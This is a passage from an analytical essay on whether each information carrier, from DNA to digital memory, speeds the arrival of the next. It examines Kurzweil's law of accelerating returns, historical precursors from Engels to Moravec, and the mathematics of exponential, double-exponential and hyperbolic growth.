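# Information carriers, the evolution of evolvability and the law of accelerating returns

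## The claim that each information carrier speeds the arrival of the next

An information carrier is a medium for storing, copying and passing on information, such as DNA, brains, speech, writing, print or digital memory. New carriers seem to have arrived faster and faster. Billions of years separate the first DNA from the first nervous systems, but only about five centuries separate the European printing press from the electronic computer. Some writers think the pace has increased because each carrier speeds up the discovery of whatever comes after it, including the next carrier.

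The best-known version of this claim is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil uses the law to forecast an AI that can pass for human in conversation by 2029 and a merger of human and machine intelligence by about 2045. If the law does not hold, forecasters who expect AI to advance ever faster can't cite four billion years of history as support and have to rely on evidence about AI alone.

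### Kurzweil's statement of the law

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolutionary processes speed up through feedback, because each stage produces more capable methods, which help create the next. He counts both biological evolution and technology as such processes, and treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In computer design, the clearest example, engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand; later they designed new ones on workstations that worked out many of the details.

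On this account, "order" grows, by which Kurzweil means how well information fits a purpose. For organisms, that purpose is survival. More data does not necessarily mean more order. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* points out that doubling the size of a file of radiation readings adds data without adding order, and that a better solution may need less data than a worse one. As order increases, the "returns" of the process also increase, meaning its speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power.

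In a second feedback loop, people put more money and effort into improving a technology once it becomes cost-effective. In the 1940s, the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects. By 2005 it took in more than a trillion dollars a year, and research budgets had grown to match. Kurzweil concludes that the growth rate must itself be growing, and he also expresses both loops as equations.

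Any single method improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off, a pattern Kurzweil calls an S-curve. As it levels off, researchers look harder for a replacement, and usually one is already in use in some niche. In the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer maintain the vacuum, and by about 1960 transistors had a strong market in portable radios. The long-run curve is therefore a chain of S-curves, with each new method taking over as an old one levels off.

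Rabbits in a new habitat multiply exponentially only until the food runs out, and the chain of information carriers might stall in the same way. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on two resources with no comparable limit: its own accumulated order, which supplies better tools, and the "chaos" of its surroundings, which supplies new variants to try. He accepts that matter and energy set a physical limit on computation, but puts it a couple of centuries off. This reply is the least secure step in the statement. Kurzweil counts at least four occasions when a new computing method replaced an exhausted one, but these don't guarantee that it will happen again.

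Kurzweil names "ever more sophisticated means of recording and manipulating information" as a primary reason for the speed-up. DNA kept a protected record of designs that had worked, and further experiments could start from that record. Better human methods of recording information did the same for technology.

### The six epochs

The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, fits the carriers into a history of the universe. Each epoch has its own place for information:

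1. Physics and chemistry: atomic structures.
2. Biology: DNA.
3. Brains: neural patterns.
4. Technology: hardware and software designs.
5. The merger of technology and human intelligence: biological methods, including those of the brain, become part of the technology.
6. The universe "wakes up": intelligence spreads outward and reorganises matter and energy to compute.

In the 2024 book, Kurzweil describes the sequence as "each stage creating the next stage from the information processing of the last". DNA produced animals with brains, and those that also had thumbs built technology. He places humanity in the fourth epoch and expects the fifth to begin when an AI passes a demanding conversation test.

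The six-epoch scheme is weaker evidence than it looks. Atoms hold structure, but nothing copies them with variations and keeps the better ones, so the first epoch is hardly a carrier in the sense that matters here. The fifth and sixth epochs are forecasts. That leaves three epochs as evidence, and the fourth groups together everything from papyrus to hard drives. Testing whether carriers speed each other up requires a more detailed list of carriers.

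### The carriers in order

**DNA.** *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* dates the last common ancestor of all present life to about 4.2 billion years ago. It estimates that this organism already had a genome of at least 2.5 million bases, enough to encode some 2,600 proteins. The order of the bases holds the information, and enzymes copy it by using each strand as a template for a new one. Natural selection affects which sequences spread, because organisms that survive and reproduce leave more copies of their DNA.

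**Nervous systems.** *Five Breakthroughs* summarises the prevailing view that the first neurons appeared around 600 million years ago. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* dates them less precisely, probably to the last part of the period that ended about 539 million years ago. In a nervous system, the connections between cells hold the information, and even a few cells can form an enormous number of different circuits. Selection happens within a lifetime, as an animal keeps the behaviour that works and drops the rest. The weakness of this carrier is that learned information is hard to copy. Kurzweil remarks that someone who has learned French cannot download it to a friend, and what an animal has learned dies with it unless another animal picks it up.

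Some animals have culture, a second form of inheritance in which they learn from each other's behaviour across generations. *The evolution of information in the major transitions* (Jablonka and Lamb, 2006) traces how nervous systems made this possible by letting animals perceive what others do. Flaked stone is the oldest durable sign of culture among human ancestors. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates that the Oldowan, the earliest well-attested toolmaking tradition, began between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. Individuals hold skills in memory and in practised movements, pass them on through imitation and teaching, and select among them by choosing what to copy and from whom.

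**Speech.** Spoken language leaves no fossils, so its date has to be inferred. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) assessed what kind of teaching each of 103 cultural traits from the Old Stone Age would have needed to survive from one generation to the next. They infer that people could explain things openly, perhaps by combining gestures with words, at least 600,000 years ago, and that the tipping point for modern language came between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. They acknowledge a weakness in the method, which depends on modern researchers judging how hard an ancient skill was to learn. Speech carries instructions and stories as well as skills, and listeners copy it by repeating what they think is worth repeating.

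**Writing, print and digital memory.** Writing is a little over 5,000 years old. It stores information outside any living body, and for most of its history scribes copied it by hand and chose which texts were worth copying. European printers began using movable type around 1450 (printing in East Asia is older). Presses then made the copies, and publishers and buyers mostly chose what was printed. Programmable computers date from the Second World War. Digital memory stores information as physical states that a machine can copy almost without error, and which programs and files survive depends on users, tests and markets. Kurzweil gives the example of speech recognition. His team spent years training one research computer on thousands of hours of speech, and any other computer could then load the finished patterns in seconds.

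Like Kurzweil, *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* treats biology and technology together, moving from early evolution to the printing press, telecommunication, computers and the internet. But genes are selected through death and reproduction, while books are selected by readers and customers, so a law that covers both has to hold across very different kinds of selection.

### What biologists mean by a major transition

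Writers who defend the sequence often borrow from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who proposed in *The major evolutionary transitions* (1995) that life had become more complex through a small number of large changes in how organisms store and transmit information. In many of these transitions, units that once reproduced independently could afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, as when free-living cells became components of a more complex cell. A major transition creates a new kind of individual, a new way of transmitting information, or both.

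Their original list has eight entries: molecules enclosed in compartments, genes joined into chromosomes, DNA and proteins, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular bodies, colonies with sterile castes, and human societies with language. Only two of these, DNA and language, are also on the list of carriers. Jablonka and Lamb set those two apart because neither combined smaller individuals into a larger one. Critics have made the same point against the list itself. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, language does not meet the criterion of merging free-living units, and much later work has narrowed the idea to transitions that do. *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) keeps both kinds of change in a revised list of seven.

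Neither list includes nervous systems. Jablonka and Lamb call this a serious omission and admit they made it themselves. They had looked only at information passing between individuals, whereas neural signals travel within a single individual.

The biology supports Kurzweil's view that information carriers matter, but it doesn't show that each one speeds the arrival of the next. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* stresses that changes in the machinery of inheritance alter what later lineages can evolve. Szathmáry adds that new inheritance systems tend to start out able to transmit only a few types, and later become able to transmit more possible messages than evolution could ever try. Neither point is about the pace of evolution, and Szathmáry and Maynard Smith wrote in 1995 that theory gives no reason to expect lineages to grow more complex with time.

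### Three claims in one

The theory bundles together three claims that need different evidence.

- The **storage claim**: each new carrier holds or transmits more information than the last.
- The **speed claim**: each new carrier makes adaptation or discovery faster.
- The **succession claim**: each new carrier shortens the wait for the next one.

Only the claim that each carrier speeds the arrival of the next makes the sequence self-accelerating, and it doesn't follow from the claims that each carrier adds storage and speed. For example, learning from others gave early stone toolmakers extra storage, because they could have skills that no gene encodes. It also gave them extra speed, because a group could adopt a better way of striking flakes within a lifetime, while genetic change would take many generations. Yet toolmaking grew little more complex for a very long time. *3.3 million years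 of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began* (Paige and Perreault, 2024) measured that complexity by counting the distinct steps in toolmaking. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the counts: one to six steps from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, four to seven from then until about 600,000 years ago, and five to eighteen afterwards. The craft also doesn't seem to have repeatedly died out and restarted. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap among dated African sites long enough to suggest that people had lost it.

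Toolmaking therefore went on for some 2.7 million years before it began to advance quickly. If the slow evolution of the brain, driven by something other than tools, determined when speech became possible, toolmaking would have added storage and speed without making speech, the next carrier, arrive any sooner. The example isn't conclusive, because individuals might have reinvented such simple tools on their own, in which case culture was carrying less information than it seems.

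Dates alone cannot establish whether each information carrier speeds the arrival of the next. Roughly 600 million years passed between nervous systems and stone tools, and about three million between stone tools and modern language. These dates fit the claim even if toolmaking did nothing to shorten the wait for language.

### Three ways to accelerate

"Accelerating" can describe growth curves that diverge widely over time. In exponential growth, a quantity multiplies by a constant factor in each unit of time, so its doubling time stays fixed. In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking, but the quantity is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the quantity would reach infinity at a finite date if the equation held that long.

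All three quantities start at 1 in the table below. The exponential one doubles once per step. The double-exponential one doubles once in the first step, twice in the second, four times in the third, and so on. The hyperbolic one takes three steps to double the first time, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Step | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
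| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | about 2 billion | 6 |
| 6 | 64 | about 9 billion billion | infinite |

The hyperbolic column appears to grow the most slowly until the last row. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the doubling times add up to a finite total, here six steps. Doubling times also shrink in the double-exponential column, but too slowly for their sum to be finite.

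Kurzweil's law is double-exponential. The 2005 chapter illustrates the word "singularity" with the hyperbolic function 1/x, but Kurzweil says there that real growth rates will stay finite. In 2024 he repeats the point and calls the term a metaphor. His most quoted figure needs only a simple exponential. He estimates that if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. One can get roughly this figure by crediting each decade with the rate reached at its end. Ten years at twice the starting rate, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times add up to 20,460 years. Smooth doubling over the same century gives about 14,800.

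The same distinction applies to the waits between carriers, which get shorter in both patterns. If the rate at which new carriers arrive doubles every decade, the waits keep shrinking but the arrivals continue without end. If instead each wait is a fixed fraction of the one before, the arrivals converge on a definite date, as in the hyperbolic column, and infinitely many carriers would have to appear before it.

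## Earlier versions of the theory, from Henry Adams to Carl Sagan

Most parts of Kurzweil's law are older than the electronic computer. Nineteenth-century writers held that knowledge grows out of earlier knowledge, and in 1909 the American historian Henry Adams calculated a date at which the acceleration would end. Information carriers came into the theory later, mainly through the astronomer Carl Sagan in the 1970s. Some of these writers proposed a cause for the acceleration, while others only drew a curve through dates or quantities.

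### Knowledge that grows on what it inherits

Friedrich Engels, later Karl Marx's co-author, proposed a cause while attacking the economist Thomas Malthus. Malthus had argued that population grows geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8) and food output only arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4), so that people always press against hunger. Engels (1844), in the *Deutsch-Französische Jahrbücher*, replied that Malthus had forgotten science, which advances "in proportion to the knowledge bequeathed to it by the previous generation". He concluded that science grows geometrically too, and predicted that food could keep pace with population. His evidence was what the chemists Humphry Davy and Justus Liebig had done for farming, and he did not measure the growth of knowledge. Growth in proportion to what already exists is also only exponential, so its doubling time does not shorten.

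The American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan, in *Ancient Society* (1877), applied the same idea to the whole of prehistory. He argued that each piece of knowledge helped people gain more, so the earliest inventions were the hardest to make and came furthest apart. He divided the past into savagery, barbarism and civilisation, a ranking of peoples that anthropologists have since abandoned, and took writing as the mark of civilisation. He assumed that humans had existed for 100,000 years and assigned 60,000 of them to savagery, 20,000 to early barbarism, 15,000 to the rest of barbarism and 5,000 to civilisation.

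Morgan derived these shrinking periods from the geometric rule, so they are not evidence of acceleration. He admitted that no exact measure was available. Besides the rule, he had only the observation that older remains looked simpler.

Morgan also noticed that progress could stall. He thought that even the most advanced peoples stayed at one stage until some great invention, such as domesticating animals or smelting iron, moved them on. Kurzweil's chain of S-curves follows much the same pattern, but Kurzweil expects a new method to be available when the old one reaches its limits, which Morgan did not claim.

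### Adams and the doubling of coal power

In "A Law of Acceleration", a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, Adams used coal to measure the growth of "force", by which he meant power under human control. He reckoned that the power people got from the world's coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, which is six doublings, or a 64-fold increase. Part of the rise came from better engines, which drew three or four times as much power from a ton in 1900 as in 1840. On his figures, the tonnage therefore rose only 16- to 21-fold, doubling every 14 or 15 years.

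Adams checked the ten-year doubling time against the power of ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could buy a crossing on a ship of 30,000 horsepower. Halving that for each decade back to 1835 gave 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough.

All of this is still plain exponential growth. The acceleration that is central to the law appears only in the earlier centuries, for which Adams had no statistics, so it is a guess. He supposed that force had doubled every 25 or 50 years in the eighteenth century and tentatively applied the same rate back to 1400, remarking that the exact period mattered little until people accepted the acceleration itself.

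Adams was shrewder about causes. Before he was six, he had seen the arrival of the ocean steamer, the railway, the electric telegraph and the daguerreotype (an early kind of photograph), but he never found out which of the four had done the most to speed up the others. The dates of the information carriers don't show which carrier did the most to speed up the others either. Adams also mentioned another possible cause of the speed-up, the growth in the number of people trying to harness natural forces, from a few hundred at most in 1838 to many thousands in 1905. More people would make more discoveries even if no discovery helped with the next.

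Adams predicted that an American living in the year 2000 would know how to control unlimited power, and that the theory would be proved or disproved within thirty years.

### The rule of phase and the end of thought in 1921

Adams made a more exact forecast in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History". He finished the essay on 1 January 1909, and his brother Brooks published it in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* after Henry's death. The physicist Willard Gibbs had worked out the conditions under which a substance such as water can exist as ice, liquid or vapour. Adams treated human thought as a substance that changes phase abruptly, as water does. He kept volume as a variable, but replaced pressure with "attraction", the pull of nature's forces on the mind, and temperature with acceleration.

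In Adams's account, each force that people mastered strengthened the attraction and so hurried society towards the next phase. With this feedback loop, he proposed a cause of the acceleration as well as a curve. But he gave no way to measure attraction, and he found his law of motion by trial. He first tried the path of a comet falling towards the sun, then dropped it because society had accelerated far more than the comet. He estimated that society's power had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900, or ten doublings.

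Adams settled on a rule that he took from electricity and called the law of squares. Under this rule, the average motion of each phase is the square of the average motion of the phase before it. If one phase has the value 6, the next three have the values 36, 1,296 and about 1.7 million. The rule applies in reverse to time, so the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before.

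- The mechanical phase ran from 1600, the age of Galileo and Francis Bacon, to 1900: 300 years.
- The religious phase before it lasted 300 squared, or 90,000 years.
- The electric phase would last the square root of 300, which Adams rounded to 17.5 years, and would end in 1917.
- The ethereal phase would last the square root of 17.5, about four years, and would bring thought to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

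Adams did not say plainly what would happen then. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, or the change might be as surprising as water turning to vapour. Neither happened in 1921. He had also allowed for a longer mechanical phase, lasting until 2000. The electric phase would then take 20 years and the ethereal phase four and a half, putting the end in about 2025, which has also passed.

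He also suggested that a physicist might end the mechanical phase in about 1870, when the dynamo turned attention to electricity, but he didn't work out what would follow. The next two phases would last 16.4 and 4.1 years, and thought would reach its limit in 1890, eighteen years before Adams finished the essay.

The square root of a length of time also depends on the unit, which is a deeper problem than the choice of dates. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but if the same period is written as 3,600 months, its square root is 60 months, or five years.

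| Unit used for the 300 years | Electric phase | Ethereal phase | Limit of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |

Even when the phases are measured in years, the arithmetic gives no end date. Repeated square roots of a number above one approach one, so the phases after those of 17 and 4 years last 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and all later phases last just over a year. Adams stopped the sequence at 1921 because he had run out of substances. He had ranked them from solids up through electricity to the ether, the medium that physicists believed carried light, and beyond the ether he could imagine only space and pure mathematics. Einstein's theory of relativity had already made the ether unnecessary in 1905.

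Adams offered the calculation "merely for the amusement of guessing". He wrote that if it failed to fit the facts, the physicist-historian should assign new values and try again. A law can't be refuted if its users may refit it whenever it fails, and later curves fitted to history have the same weakness.

### Korzybski's formula and Lotka's tools

The Polish-born engineer Alfred Korzybski, in *Manhood of Humanity* (1921), went back to inheritance as the cause and wrote it as a formula. He called human beings "time-binders", because they carry past achievements into the present and so start where the dead left off. Let *R* be the ratio between one generation's progress and the progress of the generation before, and let the first generation make progress *PR*. The second then makes *PR*², the third *PR*³, and generation number *T* makes *PR*ᵀ. The total over *T* generations is

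*R* / (*R* − 1) × (*PR*ᵀ − *P*).

In Korzybski's example, *R* is 2 and *T* is 10. The tenth generation makes progress of 1,024*P*, which he calls 1,024 times the progress of the first. But the first generation made 2*P*, so the correct multiple is 512, and his total of 2,046 times should be 1,023. This error doesn't weaken his argument. The constant *R* is a bigger problem, because it again gives only exponential growth.

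Korzybski did not measure *R* in any field. He conceded that progress had never followed the formula in all fields, and predicted that it would once people understood that they were time-binders. Ethics, politics and economics had fallen behind technology, and he blamed social cataclysms on the gap. This turns the formula into a standard for how progress ought to go, so Korzybski can blame any shortfall on human error without giving up the law.

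Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician who worked on populations and evolution, shifted attention from knowledge to equipment. In a 1945 article he described "exosomatic" evolution, meaning evolution outside the body. Microscopes and telescopes extend the eye, and machines extend the muscles. People acquire these aids far faster than natural selection could reshape an eye or an arm. Here the claim that a new carrier makes adaptation faster appears on its own, and it is fairly easy to believe.

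### A remark by von Neumann and a count by Price

This history often begins with the mathematician John von Neumann because of one sentence in a memoir by his friend, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology was advancing ever faster and seemed to be heading for an "essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Anders Sandberg quotes the passage in *An overview of models of technological singularity* as an early example of the idea.

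The remark is a weak basis for a theory, because the words are Ulam's paraphrase, published after von Neumann's death, and they include no mechanism, measurement or date. In mathematics, a function has no limit, finite or infinite, at an essential singularity. The term therefore better describes a point beyond which nobody can predict anything than a runaway growth curve, but Ulam doesn't say whether von Neumann meant it that precisely.

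Unlike Engels, the British-born historian of science Derek de Solla Price measured the growth of science. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) he described how the number of scientific journals had grown roughly tenfold every fifty years since the mid-eighteenth century, doubling about every fifteen years. Other measures of science, such as the number of papers, followed broadly similar curves. For once the theory had a long run of data, which fitted steady exponential growth and did not support a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

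The number of journals is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, since publications can multiply faster than discoveries. Price expected the growth to level off into an S-curve, because scientists would eventually outnumber people if it continued.

### Sagan's bits in genes, brains and books

Until the 1970s, versions of the theory tracked the accumulation of knowledge, power, tools or publications. In *The Dragons of Eden*, Sagan (1977) instead tracked information, wherever living things store it, which put genes and libraries on the same scale. He measured it in bits, each the answer to a single yes-or-no question. He estimated that the human genetic text contains about 20 billion bits, roughly the content of 4,000 books. For the brain, he estimated about 10 trillion bits, counting one for each synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another.

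Sagan then compared the information in genes and brains across the history of life. Early organisms held nearly all their information in their genes. In the Carboniferous period (about 359 to 299 million years ago), an animal appeared that had more information in its brain than in its genes. Sagan took it to be an early reptile. Athenarium's *Our bargain with nature*, an essay on the book, describes this as his symbolic turning point, after which brains grew steadily more dominant. This trend went furthest in humans, whose childhood is unusually long. Sagan thought of that childhood as a bargain with nature, a long period of dependence in exchange for time to learn.

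One explanation for why brains took over from genes is that a genome can hold only so much information. *The Origin of Intelligence*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides based partly on Sagan, attributes this limit to the errors enzymes make when they copy DNA. The longer the genome, the lower the error rate has to be to preserve its information. Above about 10 billion bits, an organism needs somewhere else to store information.

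This differs from Kurzweil's cause. A full store makes a larger one useful, but it doesn't make the larger one arrive sooner. Nor can a full store explain the origin of nervous systems. On Sagan's dating, nervous systems existed for some 250 million years before any of them held more than the genes did. Presumably they were useful because they let animals react quickly. Throughout that time, the claim that each new carrier holds more than the last was false.

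The point at which brains overtook genes depends on how the information is counted. The Texas slides count two bits for each base of DNA, because there are four possible bases, which gives 6 billion bits for the human genome. They put the number of synapses at about 100 trillion. On those figures, a human brain holds about 17,000 times as much information as the genes, compared with 500 times on Sagan's figures. Only about 2% of the genome codes for proteins, which leaves 120 million bits if nothing else counts, and the slides suggest that the ceiling for genes might then be nearer 100 million bits than 10 billion. A much smaller brain would be enough to overtake genes on that count, so the first animal with more information in its brain than in its genes would be earlier and simpler than Sagan's reptile. Human brains hold more than human genes on every count, but the Carboniferous date is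 less secure.

Sagan's third store lies outside the body, and he called it "extrasomatic", a term close to Lotka's. Writing is the main example. A library can hold more than any single brain, and it outlasts its readers. Sagan expected the next major development in human intelligence to be a partnership between intelligent people and intelligent machines, but he did not plot a curve to predict when it would happen.

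In *Xenology*, a study of what extraterrestrial life might be like, Freitas (1979) presented the same three stores of information as three curves and compared how quickly each changes. The information in genes hardly changes over a few million years. The information in brains changes a good deal over millions of years but little over thousands, while the information in cultures changes a great deal over thousands. Freitas thus combined the claim about storage with the claim about speed. Neither he nor Sagan showed that genes had hastened the arrival of brains, or that brains had hastened the arrival of culture.

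### Moravec, Coren and the step to Kurzweil

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec concentrated on the newest information store. In *Mind Children* (1988) he plotted how much computation a dollar had bought since about 1900, from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes to microchips. The amount had risen roughly a thousandfold every twenty years, which means it doubled about every two. He estimated that a machine would need about 10 trillion operations per second to match a human brain, and predicted that personal computers would reach that speed by around 2030. He also expected culture, carried by machines, to take over from genes as the main line of evolution. He argued for this takeover by analogy with earlier life, and his measurements do little to support it because they cover one technology over less than a century.

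Richard Coren, an American engineer, took the opposite approach in *The Evolutionary Trajectory* (1998), using the whole sequence from the Big Bang to the digital computer as his data. He treated the growth of information as a series of S-curves and argued that the intervals between the major steps shrink in a regular way. His account is purely a curve, and someone has to choose which events count as steps.

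Kurzweil's law, which he published in full three years later, requires both a curve of this kind and the old argument from inheritance. Sandberg lists nine meanings that writers have given to "technological singularity". He files Kurzweil's law under both accelerating change, which is exponential or faster growth from any cause, and self-improving technology, in which better technology speeds up the development of still better technology.

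## How knowledge that feeds its own growth produces different growth curves

Engels and Morgan said that knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, and Kurzweil put the idea into equations. The resulting growth can be exponential, double-exponential, fast enough to reach infinity in a finite time, or gradually slowing, depending on how strongly knowledge helps and on what else is growing.

### Kurzweil's equations and the resources he added

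Kurzweil set out his model in the 2001 essay and revised it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. The model describes computing. *V* is price-performance, the amount of computation per second that a fixed sum of money buys, and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumes that

- *V* = *c*₁*W*: computers improve in proportion to what people know about building them;
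- d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*: people add to that knowledge at a rate proportional to the power of their computers.

Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*. The solution is ordinary exponential growth, *W* = *W*₀ exp(*c*₁*c*₂*t*), where exp(*x*) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. Kurzweil's clearest example of the law is computers that help to design better computers, but in his equations this feedback does not shorten the doubling time.

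To shorten it, he adds the resources spent on computing, *N*, and assumes that they grow exponentially: *N* = *c*₃ exp(*c*₄*t*). Knowledge now grows in proportion to *N* times *V*, so that d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃ exp(*c*₄*t*) *W*, and the solution is

*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄) exp(*c*₄*t*)].

This is a double exponential, because the growth rate of knowledge itself rises exponentially, at the same rate *c*₄ as spending. Kurzweil assumed this second exponential rather than deriving it. If spending stopped growing, the doubling time of knowledge would stop shrinking.

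Kurzweil explains the rise in spending by saying that better computers attract more money. But then *N* should depend on *W*, and in his equation it depends only on the date. Sandberg notes that any positive feedback from knowledge to resources would make *W* infinite at a finite date. Even if a tenfold rise in knowledge brought in only 26% more money, *N* would be proportional to *W*^0.1 and d*W*/d*t* to *W*^1.1, which is enough for this to happen. The feedback Kurzweil describes would therefore produce faster growth than his equation does.

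The 2001 essay also contains a slip. Leaving constants aside, its final formula has the form (*B*^*t*)^*t*, which equals *B*^(*t*²), an exponential of *t* squared. The growth rate then rises by a fixed amount each year, whereas in a double exponential it rises by a fixed factor. If it is 10% in year 10, it reaches 100% in year 100, but a growth rate that doubled every decade would reach 5,120%. Sandberg's survey repeats the *t*² form, but the 2005 appendix has the correct one. The slip probably didn't affect the forecasts, because the curve that Kurzweil fitted to real computers in 2001 was a true double exponential.

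### Growth slightly faster than proportional

The appendix also derives a double exponential without any outside resources, by letting knowledge grow a little faster than in proportion to itself. The simplest equation of this kind is

d*W*/d*t* = *W* ln *W*.

The natural logarithm ln *W* rises very slowly, from 2.3 when *W* is 10 to 13.8 when *W* is a million. If *u* stands for ln *W*, the equation becomes d*u*/d*t* = *u*. So *u* grows exponentially, and *W*, which is exp(*u*), grows double-exponentially. Starting from 2, *W* reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. (Kurzweil's version has an extra *W* on the right-hand side, which changes the numbers but not the type of curve.)

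If the growth rate is *W* raised to a power above one, *W* instead becomes infinite in a finite time. For example, if d*W*/d*t* = *W*² and *W* starts at 1, the solution is *W* = 1/(1 − *t*). *W* is 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9, 100 at time 0.99 and infinite at time 1. With the same starting value and any exponent *a* above 1, *W* becomes infinite at time 1/(*a* − 1), which is time 10 for an exponent of 1.1 and time 100 for an exponent of 1.01.

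*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives a general test for whether a curve of this kind blows up. The test adds up the time *W* needs for each small rise, all the way to infinity, and the curve blows up if the total is finite. When *W* grows at a rate of *W*², the total is finite because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When the rate is *W* ln *W*, squaring *W* always takes 0.69 units of time, whether from 10 to 100 or from a million to a trillion. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many squarings, so the total is infinite. Ord also describes a family of equations whose solutions grow faster still without blowing up. One of them, with a rate of *W* ln *W* ln(ln *W*), gives a triple exponential.

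Kurzweil considered both possibilities in 2005 and preferred the logarithm. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine, given finite matter and energy, and he thought the trends so far matched a double exponential. As a mechanism, he suggested that when the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but doesn't double. He took that value to grow as the logarithm of the number of users *n*, which makes the value of the whole network proportional to *n* log *n*.

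These reasons are weak. A double exponential also passes any fixed ceiling at a finite date, so finite matter and energy count against it as well. The network argument concerns a network's value to its users, and Kurzweil doesn't show that knowledge grows at the same rate. It would also be hard to choose between the equations using data, because *W* ln *W* is larger than *W*^1.1 for every *W* from about 3 to 3.4 quadrillion. The equation that reaches infinity in finite time therefore gives slower growth for a very long time.

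The growth curve also depends on how knowledge affects computer power. Kurzweil assumes that computer power is merely proportional to knowledge, which he calls conservative because independent innovations usually multiply each other's effects. Sandberg describes a model in which Moravec included this multiplication by setting *V* = exp(*W*), where *V* is computer power and *W* is knowledge. Each new piece of knowledge then multiplies computer power by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a constant pace, computer power grows exponentially. If computers produce the knowledge, then d*W*/d*t* = exp(*W*), and *W* becomes infinite in a finite time.

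### The feedback exponent

Economists use a more general equation for the growth of knowledge:

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^φ *L*^λ.

Here *A* is the stock of knowledge, *L* is the number of researchers and *c* is their productivity. The exponent λ is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The feedback exponent φ measures how the rate of discovery depends on existing knowledge. At φ = 1, twice the knowledge lets each researcher discover twice as much per year. At φ = 0, existing knowledge makes no difference. Below 0, each researcher discovers less per year as knowledge grows, because earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

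In the table below, *A* starts at 1, knowledge initially grows at 2% a year, and λ is 1. The number of researchers either stays fixed or grows by 1% a year.

| φ | Fixed *L*, year 100 | Fixed *L*, year 200 | Growing *L*, year 100 | Growing *L*, year 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 | 7.4 | 54.6 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 54.6 | 31 | about 354,000 |
| 1.1 | 9.3 | 165 | 67 | infinite since year 179 |
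| 1.5 | infinite | infinite | infinite since year 69 | infinite |

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows toward zero when φ is below 1, stays exponential when φ is 1, and reaches infinity when φ is above 1. At φ = 0.5, for instance, the growth rate falls from 2% to 1% over the first century. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) finds the same threshold in a model of research with AI, where growth lasts at φ below 1 only if the research inputs keep rising.

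If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate *n* and φ is below 1, growth settles at λ*n*/(1 − φ) a year instead of fading. This is 2% in the table's row for φ = 0.5. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) gives the same result, that the long-run growth rate is the growth rate of research effort multiplied by the degree of increasing returns.

Kurzweil's 2005 model is the case where φ is 1 and *L* grows, with spending in place of researchers. His double exponential depends on φ being exactly 1. With any value below 1, the same rise in spending produces ordinary exponential growth in the long run, and with any value above 1, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time.

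The rows for φ = 0.5 with growing *L* and φ = 1 with fixed *L* have the same numbers. A record of steady exponential growth, such as Price's count of journals, therefore can't show how strongly knowledge feeds its own growth unless we also know how many researchers there were.

Some theorists have argued that φ must be exactly 1. According to Sandberg, they reason that if φ is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite in the future, and if φ is below 1, it must have started from zero at some date in the past. Sandberg rejects this argument because a growth equation doesn't have to hold for all time. Growth may be hyperbolic for a while and then level off, as in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026), where a limit on resources eventually slows the rate of discovery.

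### When knowledge feeds the people who produce it

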